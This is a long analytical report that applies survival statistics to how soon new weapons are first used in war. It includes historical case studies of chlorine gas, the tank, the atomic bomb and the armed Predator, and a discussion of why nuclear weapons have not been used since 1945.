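For the thirteen weapons, the estimated share used in war after 45 years is 69 percent by cumulative incidence and 71 percent by Kaplan-Meier. Cumulative incidence is better for estimating what share of new weapons will ever see combat, since it counts retirement as one of the ways a weapon can end up unused. Kaplan-Meier estimates how likely a weapon is to be used if its owner keeps it, but only if retired weapons were otherwise like the rest. They probably weren't, since armies are more willing to scrap a weapon they don't expect to need.

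These percentages only illustrate the method, because thirteen hand-picked cases can't give the true rate at which new weapons reach combat. The median wait is 14 years in this selection, compared with about three years in the full list of 32 new weapons. The wait is longer here mostly because this selection has a larger share of unused weapons and includes the MOAB, one of the comparison rows.

Even if the thirteen weapons had been a random sample, the curve would be very uncertain. The standard formula for its spread, from the statistician Major Greenwood, gives a 95 percent range of roughly 12 to 65 percent for the share still unused after 15 years. The right-hand end is even less certain, because each drop there rests on a handful of weapons. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests, as a rule of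 thumb, cutting the curve off once fewer than five patients remain. By that rule this curve should end at 29 years, before it reaches nerve agents.

### The hazard rate

A survival curve gives the share of weapons still unused at each age. The *hazard rate* is the chance of first use in a given year for a weapon not yet used. The simplest estimate borrows from epidemiology, where, as Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* explains, researchers divide the number of new cases by the total time that everyone spent at risk:

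hazard rate = first uses ÷ weapon-years of exposure

Each weapon counts for one weapon-year for every year from its first successful test until its first use, its retirement or the present. The nine weapons that were used add up to about 91 weapon-years, and the four that were never used add 228, for a total of 319. Nine first uses over 319 weapon-years is a rate of 2.8 percent a year. Leaving out the unused weapons would give 9 ÷ 91, or about 10 percent a year, more than three times as high.

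A single figure like this assumes that the rate is constant, as CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* points out, and for these weapons it plainly isn't:

| Time since first successful test | First uses | Weapon-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3 | 11 | 26% |
| From 1 to 15 years | 5 | 110 | 4.6% |
| After 15 years | 1 | 198 | 0.5% |

A constant hazard rate of 2.8 percent a year would leave about 65 percent of weapons unused after 15 years, but the survival curve shows 38 percent unused. Forecasts based on a hazard rate should therefore use the rate for weapons of a similar age.

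The fall has two possible explanations. Each weapon may become less likely to be used as it ages, perhaps because non-use becomes a habit or the weapon goes out of date. Or each weapon's chance of use may stay the same, but the likelier ones are used early, leaving the less likely ones behind. Both explanations produce the same curve, and thirteen cases are too few to tell which is right. If the second is right, a weapon that has gone unused for 15 years is no less likely to be used than when it was new, and the long wait is only evidence that its chance was low from the start.

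### Counting only years of opportunity

The calculation so far counts years of peace and years of war equally. A stricter version counts a year only if a country with the weapon in service had an opportunity to use it that year. The counts below are rough judgments, and others would make some of them differently.

| Weapon | Opportunity years | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, tank, V-2, Sidewinder, armed Predator | 1 each | the year of first use |
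| F-117 | 3 | American attacks in Grenada (1983), Libya (1986) and Panama (1989) |
| Tomahawk | 4 | the same three, then Iraq (1991) |
| MOAB | 15 | Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003–2017 |
| Nerve agents | 18 | Germany 1942–45, the United States in Vietnam 1965–73, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan from 1980, Iraq in 1984 |
| Neutron warhead | 1 | Iraqi tanks, 1991 |
| Anti-satellite weapon | 5 | Russia's war in Ukraine, 2022–2026 |
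| Thermonuclear bomb, intercontinental missile | 0 or 16 each | depends on which wars count |

The last row is the hardest to work out. If hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles are useful only against another nuclear power, neither has had an opportunity for use, since no two nuclear powers have fought a large enough war. If they would also have been useful against the cities and bases that nuclear powers bombed with other weapons, then the wars in Vietnam (1965–73), Iraq (1991 and 2003) and Ukraine (since 2022) alone add up to 16 years of opportunity.

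With the 16 years included, there are nine first uses in 83 opportunity years, or 11 percent a year. Without them, there are nine in 51, or 18 percent. Both rates are several times the 2.8 percent for calendar years, and the median wait drops from 14 calendar years to three or four opportunity years. Five of the nine first uses came in the weapon's first opportunity year.

The ranking of the weapons changes too. Among those used, the F-117 looked slow at eight and a half years, but *Up From Kitty Hawk*, an Air Force Magazine chronology, lists it as operational only from 1983 and in use by the third of the three American attacks that followed. The Tomahawk's 15 years shrink to four. The MOAB and nerve agents still look slow. The Air Force built the MOAB to put pressure on Saddam Hussein but did not use it in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force drops ‘mother of all bombs’ in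 Afghanistan* (2017).

Counting this way biases the result towards fast use. Every used weapon has at least one opportunity year, because its first use shows there was one, while an unused weapon may have none and so add nothing to the sum. The far end of the survival curve also becomes meaningless. With the 16 years included, nerve agents have the longest wait of any weapon, used or unused, so their first use takes the curve to zero. That would imply that every weapon is used within 18 years of opportunity.

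### One weapon with no uses at all

A forecaster may also want a figure for a single weapon from its own record. Dividing zero uses by 69 years gives a hazard rate of zero for the intercontinental missile, which is surely too low. The *rule of succession*, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. After S successes in T trials, the chance of a success on the next trial is:

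(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

The rule in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one in which the weapon was used and one in which it wasn't. If the missile's record is rounded to 70 years without use, the chance of first use next year is 1 ÷ 72, or 1.4 percent.

But nothing in the record makes a year the right length for a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Taking the decade as one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. Splitting it into ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52 percent, on the same evidence. The missile has the same problem, especially over long periods:

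| Length of one trial | Chance of first use in next 10 years | Chance of first use in next 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | – | 33% |
| 10 years | 11.1% | 47% |
| 1 year | 12.3% | 49.6% |
| No fixed unit | 12.5% | 50% |

The answers differ because each choice of unit implies a different starting belief. Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every chance of success per trial from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Treating 70 years as one trial therefore implies that in 1957 the missile had a 50 percent chance of going 70 years unused, while counting each year as a trial implies a chance of 1 in 71.

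The last row of the table uses the fix that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for an event that has never happened. After T years without the event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). For the missile, unused for 70 years, the chance of no use in the next ten is 1 ÷ (1 + 10/70), or 87.5 percent. Changing the unit of time scales t and T equally, so the result is the same.

The repaired rule still counts the imaginary success, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it will do badly where there was good reason to expect a long wait. This is a serious limitation for a missile built largely to deter attack. In the worked example, the rate for weapons older than 15 years is 0.5 percent a year, which implies only about a 5 percent chance of first use over ten years, less than half of Laplace's figure. But that rate is based on a single first use, of nerve agents, so it isn't very reliable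 either.

Laplace recognized that understanding what causes an event matters more than counting how often it has happened. According to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), he took 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen, which by his rule made the chance of its failing to rise tomorrow 1 in 1,826,215. He added that anyone who understood what governs days and seasons could be far more confident. Knowing why a weapon has stayed unused should likewise change a forecast more than the choice between counting in years and counting in decades, although nobody understands war as well as astronomers understand the Earth's rotation.

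### Which way the list is biased

No formula can make up for a badly chosen list, and most of the likely errors make first use look too fast.

Choosing famous weapons raises the base rate, for the reason given earlier, but a smaller effect lowers it. Some weapons, such as the hydrogen bomb, are famous partly because nobody has used them in war. In a sample of only thirteen, such cases can outweigh the first effect.

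Leaving out cancelled weapons also raises the rate, and lists of weapons rarely include them. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* mentions three early American drones of this kind. The Kettering Bug, a flying torpedo from the First World War, was never used. The DASH helicopter drone carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but the Navy retired it without using them in combat. The Air Force fired a guided missile from a modified Firebee target drone in December 1971, but lost interest in drones as the Vietnam War wound down. Adding all three to the thirteen would cut the share ever used from 69 percent to 56 percent. The Kaplan-Meier curve would move much less, because it drops each weapon from the count at cancellation, so it does little to correct this bias.

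If the 1971 Firebee launch was the first successful test of a drone firing guided missiles, the delay before armed drones were used in war was almost 30 years, not the eight months counted for the Predator. The 2001 date is defensible because the Firebee version never went into service, but it counts only the version that succeeded. Using the 1971 date raises the median delay for the nine weapons that were used from 5 years to 8.5, but raises the median on the survival curve only from 14 to 15.

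Secrecy can bias the rate in either direction. When a government uses a weapon and admits it years later, the weapon is counted as unused in the meantime, and the rate comes out too low. But governments also hide weapons they haven't used, and leaving those off the list makes the rate too high. The F-117 first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not reveal it until November 1988, so a list drawn up in 1987 would have missed six years of non-use. Late news of secret uses is probably the larger problem for weapons whose effects look much like those of ordinary ones.

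Finally, armies finish some weapons because they need them for a war, and including these makes the rate too high for weapons developed in peacetime. Of the thirteen weapons, 38 percent were used within six years, but the share falls to 20 percent without the tank, the V-2 and the atomic bomb, which were all products of a world war. The MOAB was also rushed. DSIAC's *What to Know About the GBU-43/B, ‘Mother of All Bombs’* (2017) says that its developers took only nine weeks, to have it ready for the invasion of Iraq. According to the Air Force Armament Museum, the first one reached the region on 11 April 2003, two days after American troops had taken central Baghdad. The bomb was not used for another 14 years.

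## Why were some weapons used within months?

Chlorine gas, the tank, the atomic bomb and the armed Predator drone all reached combat within about eight months of first working. Chlorine and the bomb took about three weeks, mainly because the people in charge had already decided to use them by the time the weapons passed their tests.

### Chlorine at Ypres

In the autumn of 1914, the war in France and Belgium settled into lines of trenches that neither side could break. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to look for chemicals that would drive soldiers out of the trenches. Its first attempts failed. In October, German guns fired shells containing an irritant at British and Indian troops, who did not notice it, according to *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones 2015). On 31 January 1915, the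 Germans fired about 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów in Poland, but the liquid inside did not evaporate in the cold. French soldiers had fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas as early as August 1914, with equally little effect.

Armies used irritants in combat before chlorine. This report's list dates the chlorine cloud separately because chlorine was the first gas an army released in quantities large enough to kill many people.

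Fritz Haber, the chemist who had discovered how to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders in the German trenches and letting the wind carry it across. He would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them. Chlorine was readily available, and because it is heavier than air, it would sink into the enemy's trenches. Jones places the proposal after the earlier failures, but gas troops were already training in January, so Haber had probably made it by about the end of 1914.

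The army abandoned a trial near Cologne in January because the gas was too dangerous, and decided to try it in battle instead. Gas troops posing as disinfection crews began reaching the Ypres area of Belgium in February. On 2 April a small test cloud injured Haber. The 20-day lag is counted from that test, but the attack didn't depend on its result, since the gas troops were already at the front.

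According to Jones, two senior commanders objected to using gas on moral and military grounds. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led an army on the Western Front, also worried that the Allies would benefit more from gas once they had it, because the wind there usually blows from the west. Falkenhayn went ahead. The Germans believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to respond, and he saw the attack mainly as cover for moving troops to the Eastern Front.

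Weather caused most of the remaining delay. The crews waited two weeks for a favourable wind, moved 6,000 cylinders from the south of Ypres to the north, and then postponed the attack twice more. Enemy shells hit some of the cylinders, and the gas killed three Germans and injured 50.

On 22 April the German infantry waited in packed trenches until the wind turned late in the afternoon and crews released about 150 tonnes of chlorine along six kilometres of front. The French and North African troops opposite had no protection, and most of them fled. By nightfall the Germans had advanced about four kilometres, the biggest gain since trench warfare began, but they had too few reserves to exploit it. Jones puts the dead at between 800 and 1,400 and calls the often-repeated figure of 5,000 an Allied exaggeration. At least two German deserters had warned the Allies, but earlier gases had been so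 feeble that Allied commanders expected little from this one.

### Getting round the Hague declaration

Germany, France and Britain had all promised not to do something very close to this. They had joined a declaration from the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. Britain joined last, in August 1907, as letters published by its foreign ministry confirm (FCDO 1907). The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* gives the text, which commits them not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The declaration applied only to wars between states that had joined, and it lapsed if an outsider entered the war on either side.

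That wording left two gaps. On a literal reading, the ban did not cover gas released from cylinders, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Nor did it cover a shell that scattered shrapnel as well as gas, because spreading gas was not the shell's "sole object". The Hague rules on land warfare separately banned poison and poisoned weapons, but German lawyers later argued that gas was not "poison" in that sense. They also described Ypres as a reprisal for the French grenades, and some said that the Hague agreements did not apply to the war.

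*Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (Vec, 2017) shows that almost all of these arguments were made after the event. Historians have found no documents that establish Germany's motive at the time. Haber told a parliamentary inquiry in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently checked the legal position himself and was sure he was breaking no law. Vec points out that the claim of reprisal undercuts this defence, because a reprisal is a response in kind to someone else's breach and so assumes the ban was in force.

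The British government rejected the literal reading. According to Hansard (1915), the record of Britain's Parliament, the minister Harold Tennant told MPs on 18 May that the ban was obviously meant to cover any means of spreading the gas.

The treaty loophole probably had little effect on the decision to use gas. In 1902 the German General Staff had published a handbook holding that a state at war may use any means that achieve its aim, limited only by military custom. Officers who believed this would probably have used gas under a tighter treaty too, though they would have found it harder to defend afterwards.

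Five days after the attack at Ypres, the British cabinet authorised Lord Kitchener, the war minister, to use whatever his scientists could invent. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months later. Rupprecht was right that the wind would favour the Allies. Of about 220 gas-cloud attacks during the war, the British launched 150 and the Germans 50.

### The tank at Flers

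The tank was also a response to trench warfare. In October 1914 Ernest Swinton, a British Army engineer, proposed an armoured vehicle on tracks that could cross trenches and crush barbed wire under machine-gun fire. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, set up a committee to develop one in early 1915. A year later the army showed a prototype, nicknamed "Mother", at Hatfield Park, north of London.

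Ministers watched a demonstration of a prototype tank on 2 February 1916. Kitchener called tanks "mechanical toys", according to Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*, but David Lloyd George, the minister of munitions, saw their potential. He ordered 100 on 12 February, according to the National Army Museum.

Building the machines and training the crews took most of the next seven months. The Tank Museum's *The First Tank Battle* describes one crewman, Cyril Coles, who enlisted in February, trained for five months and left for France in August. A photograph in the museum's *The First Tanks* shows crews marching between London stations on their way to France on 24 August, 22 days before tanks went into battle.

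Several people wanted to delay using the tank. Churchill hoped to hold it back until there were about a thousand, then win a great battle by surprise, according to the journalist Charles Repington, quoted by Spartacus Educational. Swinton also opposed using tanks while there were only a few, according to Weapons and Warfare. The decision belonged to Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France.

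Accounts of Haig's view conflict. Spartacus Educational writes that he was happy to wait because he had doubts. According to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, he was confident in the tank, but his staff wanted to save it for a mass attack. These accounts may describe different months. By September the French, under heavy attack at Verdun, were pressing Haig to draw German troops away, and his offensive on the Somme had stalled. He ordered his commanders to use whatever tanks were ready.

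On 15 September 1916 the British army had 49 tanks for the attack near Flers and Courcelette. Only 15 reached the front line, according to Cheshire Roll's *Battle of Flers Courcelette*, a local memorial site, though other counts put the number that set off above 30. The troops took several villages and gained about two kilometres in three days, but rain and German reinforcements stopped them. Haig ended the attack on 22 September, but the tanks had impressed him enough that he asked for more. The German command at first thought it could defeat the tank and had no need to copy it, according to *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916*.

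The most serious charge against Haig, according to History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916*, is that he gave away the secret of the tank for a small gain. Critics argued that surprise would work only once, and that a thousand tanks might have broken the German line. But nobody in September 1916 knew how tanks would behave in battle, and many broke down before they reached the enemy. A thousand untried tanks would have had the same faults. Losing secrecy also did less harm than the critics feared. The British still surprised the Germans when they attacked with over 400 tanks at Cambrai in November 1917.

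If Haig had waited for an attack on that scale, the tank's lag would have been about 22 months instead of seven and a half. He was under pressure from an ally when he chose not to wait.

### The atomic bomb

The Interim Committee recommended dropping the atomic bomb on Japan six weeks before anyone knew that it worked. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up the committee in May 1945 with President Truman's approval. According to the Nuclear Museum, its official task was to study wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation, which did not include whether to use the bomb.

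At the meeting of 31 May, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The members discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. The committee favoured dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

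Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the fullest case for a demonstration, in a report of 11 June. The group's chairman, James Franck, had served in Haber's gas troops at Ypres 30 years earlier. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because other countries would work out how to build the bomb. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America the trust it needed for an agreement to control the weapon, and would start an arms race. The report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with international approval.

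Four physicists on the committee's Scientific Panel, including Lawrence, disagreed with Franck. They concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. But they shared some of his concern about other countries. In Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb. On 21 June the committee confirmed its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. It wanted Truman to mention the weapon to the Russians when he met them at Potsdam in July. Ralph Bard, the navy's representative on the committee, then had second thoughts and urged a warning a few days ahead. Britain also had to consent, under a wartime agreement quoted by the Office of the Historian, and did so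 in early July.

The success of the Trinity test on 16 July removed the last technical doubt about a plan that was already under way. Within hours, the cruiser *Indianapolis* left San Francisco for Tinian with parts of Little Boy. On 25 July the army ordered its air force to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. The next day the Allies demanded Japan's surrender without mentioning an atomic bomb, and Japan's prime minister dismissed the demand. On 6 August an American bomber dropped Little Boy on Hiroshima. The bomb killed at least 70,000 people by the end of the year, and some estimates are twice that.

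Historians still disagree about how much of a decision there was to make. Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947 as a considered choice that had spared both sides an invasion of Japan. The historian Gar Alperovitz agrees that American leaders had a real choice but thinks they chose badly. He argues that Japan was close to surrender, and that Truman's advisers knew of other ways to end the war but preferred the bomb partly because it would give them leverage over the Soviet Union. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that American leaders never looked hard for ways to avoid using the bomb, because they had assumed since Roosevelt's presidency that they would use it if it was ready in time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote in his memoirs that Truman's decision was one of "noninterference" with existing plans.

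The committee's work fits Bernstein's and Groves's accounts better than Stimson's. The committee had a different official task and discussed the idea of a demonstration over lunch, and those who wanted to hold back had to make the case. Still, people inside the government, including Franck and Bard, did ask for another course. The short lag doesn't help settle Alperovitz's argument about motives, because the government would have moved quickly whether it wanted to impress the Soviet Union or was simply following its plan.

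### The armed Predator

The CIA used unarmed Predators to look for Osama bin Laden after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998. Twice in the autumn of 2000, operators thought they had him on camera, but officials could not organise a strike in time, according to Whittle (2022). Putting a missile on the drone would remove that delay.

The push to arm the Predator came mostly from the Air Force, particularly General John Jumper, who became its chief of staff in 2001, and from a small Pentagon office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth*. A Predator first fired a Hellfire missile successfully in February 2001. Engineers had reason to worry that it wouldn't work. According to Jalopnik's *The Q-1 Predator Became A History-Changing Deadly Missile Slinger 15 Years Ago*, heavy attack helicopters normally fired the Hellfire from low altitude,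 while the Predator was a fibreglass aircraft with a 115-horsepower engine. A single missile weighed about 100 pounds, the most the drone's mounts could bear. Jalopnik dates the final tests to about six months before the first combat shot.

The missile was ready before officials had decided who could fire it. George Tenet, the CIA's director, doubted that his agency should. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he had wanted to know who in the chain of command would fire it, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military control.

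The September 11 attacks removed most of the political hesitation. President Bush lifted a 25-year-old ban on assassinations and broadened the CIA's authority to kill or capture al-Qaeda members, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Whittle writes that armed Predators were in Uzbekistan, on Afghanistan's northern border, three days after the attacks.

On 7 October, the first night of the American air campaign, a Predator flew to the outskirts of Kandahar to target Mullah Omar, the leader of Afghanistan's Taliban government. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) describes how an Air Force captain and a sergeant controlled the drone by satellite from the CIA's campus in Virginia, about 7,000 miles away. It fired a Hellfire missile at an empty truck beside the building where the Taliban leaders were, and they escaped.

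Chuck Wald, the general running the air campaign, had not known the shot was coming. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Wood, 2015) reports that he was so angry that he was ready to threaten to call off the entire opening campaign unless he got control of the CIA's drone. His deputy, David Deptula, told The Atlantic that it was still unclear who had given the order, and that aircraft two minutes away could have hit the building itself.

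Early press reports gave a different account. CBS News repeated a *New Yorker* story that a CIA drone had found Omar but could not get military permission to fire. Both accounts could be partly right if commanders refused a strike on the building and someone then allowed one on the truck. Either way, the dispute over authority did not delay the first shot, and it peaked only after the missile landed.

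### What the four cases share

| Weapon | War at the time of first use | Problem | Enemy's ability to reply in kind | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 9 months old | trench deadlock | Britain took five months | Falkenhayn, over the objections of two commanders |
| Tank | 2 years old | trench deadlock | German tanks first fought in 1918 | Haig, against his staff's advice |
| Atomic bomb | 3½ years old for the United States | ending the war with Japan | none | Truman, on the advice of a small committee |
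| Armed Predator | first night | too slow a strike on a target in view | none | Bush and a few officials, with the line of command unclear |

The enemy's inability to reply looks like the most important of these conditions, but the attackers sometimes misjudged it. Germany expected a long monopoly on gas, but it lasted five months. Falkenhayn might have hesitated if he had believed Rupprecht's forecast that the Allies would respond with gas of their own. In the other three cases, the attacker correctly expected no quick reply.

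Secrecy limited each decision to a small group and kept out people who might have objected. The public had no chance to debate any of the four weapons before its first use. Objectors inside the group got some hearing, but none had the power to stop the weapon. Haig's staff could argue with him, and the Scientific Panel considered the case for a demonstration. The Predator is the partial exception, since Tenet's doubts carried weight until September 2001.

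These shared features don't prove much on their own, because the four cases are among the fastest on the list. Germany was also at war and had a small circle in charge, but it never used the nerve agents it held.

### Did urgency shorten the wait, or finish the weapon?

War could produce short lags by making governments quicker to use weapons they already have, or by making them finish weapons they would otherwise have developed slowly or dropped. In the first case, any untried weapon in storage becomes much more likely to be used once a war starts. In the second, the short lags are a poor guide to how soon weapons developed in peacetime will be used.

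Chlorine and the atomic bomb fit the second explanation better. Haber and Stimson had an occasion to use the weapon before they had a working one, and the test was a late step in preparing an attack. The time from proposal to first use ranged from roughly four months for chlorine to almost two years for the tank and more than five years for the bomb, counted from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. The time from test to first use ranged only from about three weeks to about eight months across all four cases. Some weapons are harder to make than others, but urgent programmes rarely delay using them once they work.

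The Predator is the best evidence for the first explanation. It fired its first test missile in peacetime and its first combat shot 26 days after the September attacks. But the weapon was still being finished for part of those 26 days, and according to Whittle, the Bush administration had already told the Pentagon and the CIA to have armed Predators hunting bin Laden by early autumn. Without the attacks, the first shot might have come a few months later, or Tenet's doubts might have delayed it much longer. The attacks clearly settled whether the Predator would be allowed to fire, but it is harder to say how much sooner it fired because of them.

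A weapon built for a particular war can also be used in it only if it is ready before the war ends. The atomic bomb was ready 30 days before Japan announced its surrender, and if it had been finished after the war, it would have gone unused until a later one. Weapons that armies rush to build for one war therefore tend to have either a very short lag before first use or a very long one, so their average lag is a poor estimate for either group.

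## Why have nuclear weapons not been used in war since 1945?

The atomic bomb reached combat faster than any other weapon on the list except chlorine, but in the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. On 10 August 1945, when another bomb was about a week from being ready, Truman ordered that nobody drop it without his express authority. Japan announced its surrender five days later. A forecast made that September from the bomb's record of two attacks within a month of its first test would have predicted more attacks.

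No country has used a thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb in war. These bombs use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The United States exploded the first thermonuclear device in November 1952, with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was the size of a small building and needed refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid, so no aircraft could have carried it. The list therefore dates the weapon from 1954, when the United States tested designs that aircraft could carry.

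### Five explanations

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has an obvious reason not to strike first, which may well be why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other. But most wars that nuclear powers have fought since 1945 were against countries without nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) proposed a moral explanation. People came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable in themselves, so leaders either rule them out on principle or expect an outcry if they use them. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* credits the taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against the weapons. A 1954 hydrogen bomb test did a lot to start that movement, because its fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and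 Is Putin About to Break It?*, Tannenwald also credits states without nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers.

The political scientist T. V. Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition" rather than a taboo. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he argues that nuclear powers deter themselves because the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that any state responsible for one would badly damage its reputation. Unlike a leader bound by a taboo, one who follows a tradition still weighs the harms of using nuclear weapons, and a large enough gain could outweigh them.

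The economist Thomas Schelling, who devoted his 2005 Nobel lecture to the question, thought the restraint was a convention. Two enemies in a limited war usually can't negotiate its limits, so they need one that both will recognise without discussion. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but with "only small ones" or "only against troops", each side could draw the line in a different place. On this view, using a tiny nuclear shell breaks the convention as much as using a large one, even if the tiny one does less damage than an ordinary air raid.

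Finally, nuclear weapons may be poorly suited to most wars. Troops can spread out, guerrillas offer few targets worth a nuclear bomb, fallout can drift onto one's own side, and ordinary bombs are often enough.

These explanations overlap, but they imply different outcomes when a nuclear power fights an enemy that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Deterrence alone would not stop the nuclear power from using them unless the enemy had a nuclear-armed ally. Low usefulness would stop it only until it found a suitable target. Only a taboo should prevent use that is both safe for the attacker and militarily useful.

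### When governments considered it

None of the enemies in the table had nuclear weapons of its own.

| Occasion | Who considered or threatened use | Nuclear powers behind the enemy | Main reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Soviet Union | few good targets, allies' alarm, fear of a wider war |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958 | United States | Soviet Union | fear of escalation, opinion abroad |
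| Vietnam, 1966–72 | United States | Soviet Union and China | few good targets, fear of a wider war |
| Iraq, 1991 | United States | none | many warheads needed for little gain |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia | United States, Britain and France, with no treaty promise | unknown |

In late November 1950 a Chinese offensive began driving American troops back through Korea. On 30 November Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, writes that this was untrue, but Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use the bomb. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, had studied the option earlier that month. He found few suitable targets and thought using it might bring in the Soviet Union and would turn people across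 Asia against the United States.

President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Minutes of a meeting that March record that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. In May his advisers approved plans that included atomic attacks if the truce talks failed, but the two sides signed an armistice in July. Tannenwald's supporters can point out that the inhibition was evidently strong enough by 1953 for a president to complain about it, and her critics that he did not share it and saw it as an obstacle to American policy.

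In March 1955, while China was threatening islands held by Taiwan, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets just as one would use a bullet. When China began shelling the islands again in August 1958, the US Air Force planned to strike Chinese airfields with atomic bombs if China tried to take them. Eisenhower insisted that American forces start with conventional weapons and kept any nuclear decision for himself, because he was worried about Soviet retaliation and opinion abroad. Within weeks, Taiwan used Sidewinder missiles, which had never been used in combat, while the United States held back a weapon it had last used 13 years earlier. Eisenhower's worry therefore can't have been that the weapon was new.

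The military case for using nuclear weapons was weakest in Vietnam. In 1966 four scientists who advised the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons there and found that it would bring no decisive advantage. They also warned that if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the guerrillas, large American bases would make far better targets than anything the guerrillas had. In early 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland had a secret plan to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam, and President Johnson stopped it when he found out. In a White House recording from April 1972, President Nixon talks of using a nuclear bomb, and his adviser Henry Kissinger replies that it would be too much. The United States pulled out its troops the next year, and South Vietnam lost the war in 1975.

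Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 and no nuclear-armed state to protect it. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had his staff work out what it would take to seriously damage one Iraqi armoured division spread out in the desert. They said a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and he wrote in his memoirs that this confirmed his doubts about using them. James Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that President George H. W. Bush had decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

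Russia has made nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most pointedly that September, when its troops were retreating. Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so nobody can tell whether the estimate was right. American officials privately warned Russia of severe consequences, and the leaders of China and India made their disapproval known. Any of this could have helped prevent nuclear use, as could the lack of a good target, since Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front. Outsiders have no Russian records comparable to the White House minutes, so any confident account of President Putin's reasons is a guess.

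### How the explanations fare

Deterrence explains more than it first seems to, because a nuclear power backed the enemy in four of the five cases. U.S. presidents plainly worried about the Soviet Union during the Korean War and the Taiwan crises. But no nuclear power protected Iraq, or Argentina when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, so fear of retaliation can't explain why nuclear weapons weren't used against either country.

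Low military usefulness easily explains why nuclear weapons weren't used in Iraq, the Falklands, Vietnam and much of the Korean War. It is a weaker explanation for the Taiwan crisis of 1958, when the Air Force thought it needed atomic bombs and the president still said no, though Soviet backing for China may be enough to explain his refusal. Someone who credits the taboo could also reply that the taboo itself affects usefulness. Officers who expect a president to refuse will put less effort into finding good uses for a weapon, which may make it less useful over several decades.

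Reputation comes up in most of the American cases, from Nitze's worry about Asia to Eisenhower's about world opinion. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, a secret American policy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that there would be more moral doubt in other countries, particularly in Western Europe. This supports Paul's account without doing much to weaken Tannenwald's. A leader fears for his country's reputation only if other people would condemn what it did, so Paul's tradition depends partly on other people holding something like Tannenwald's taboo.

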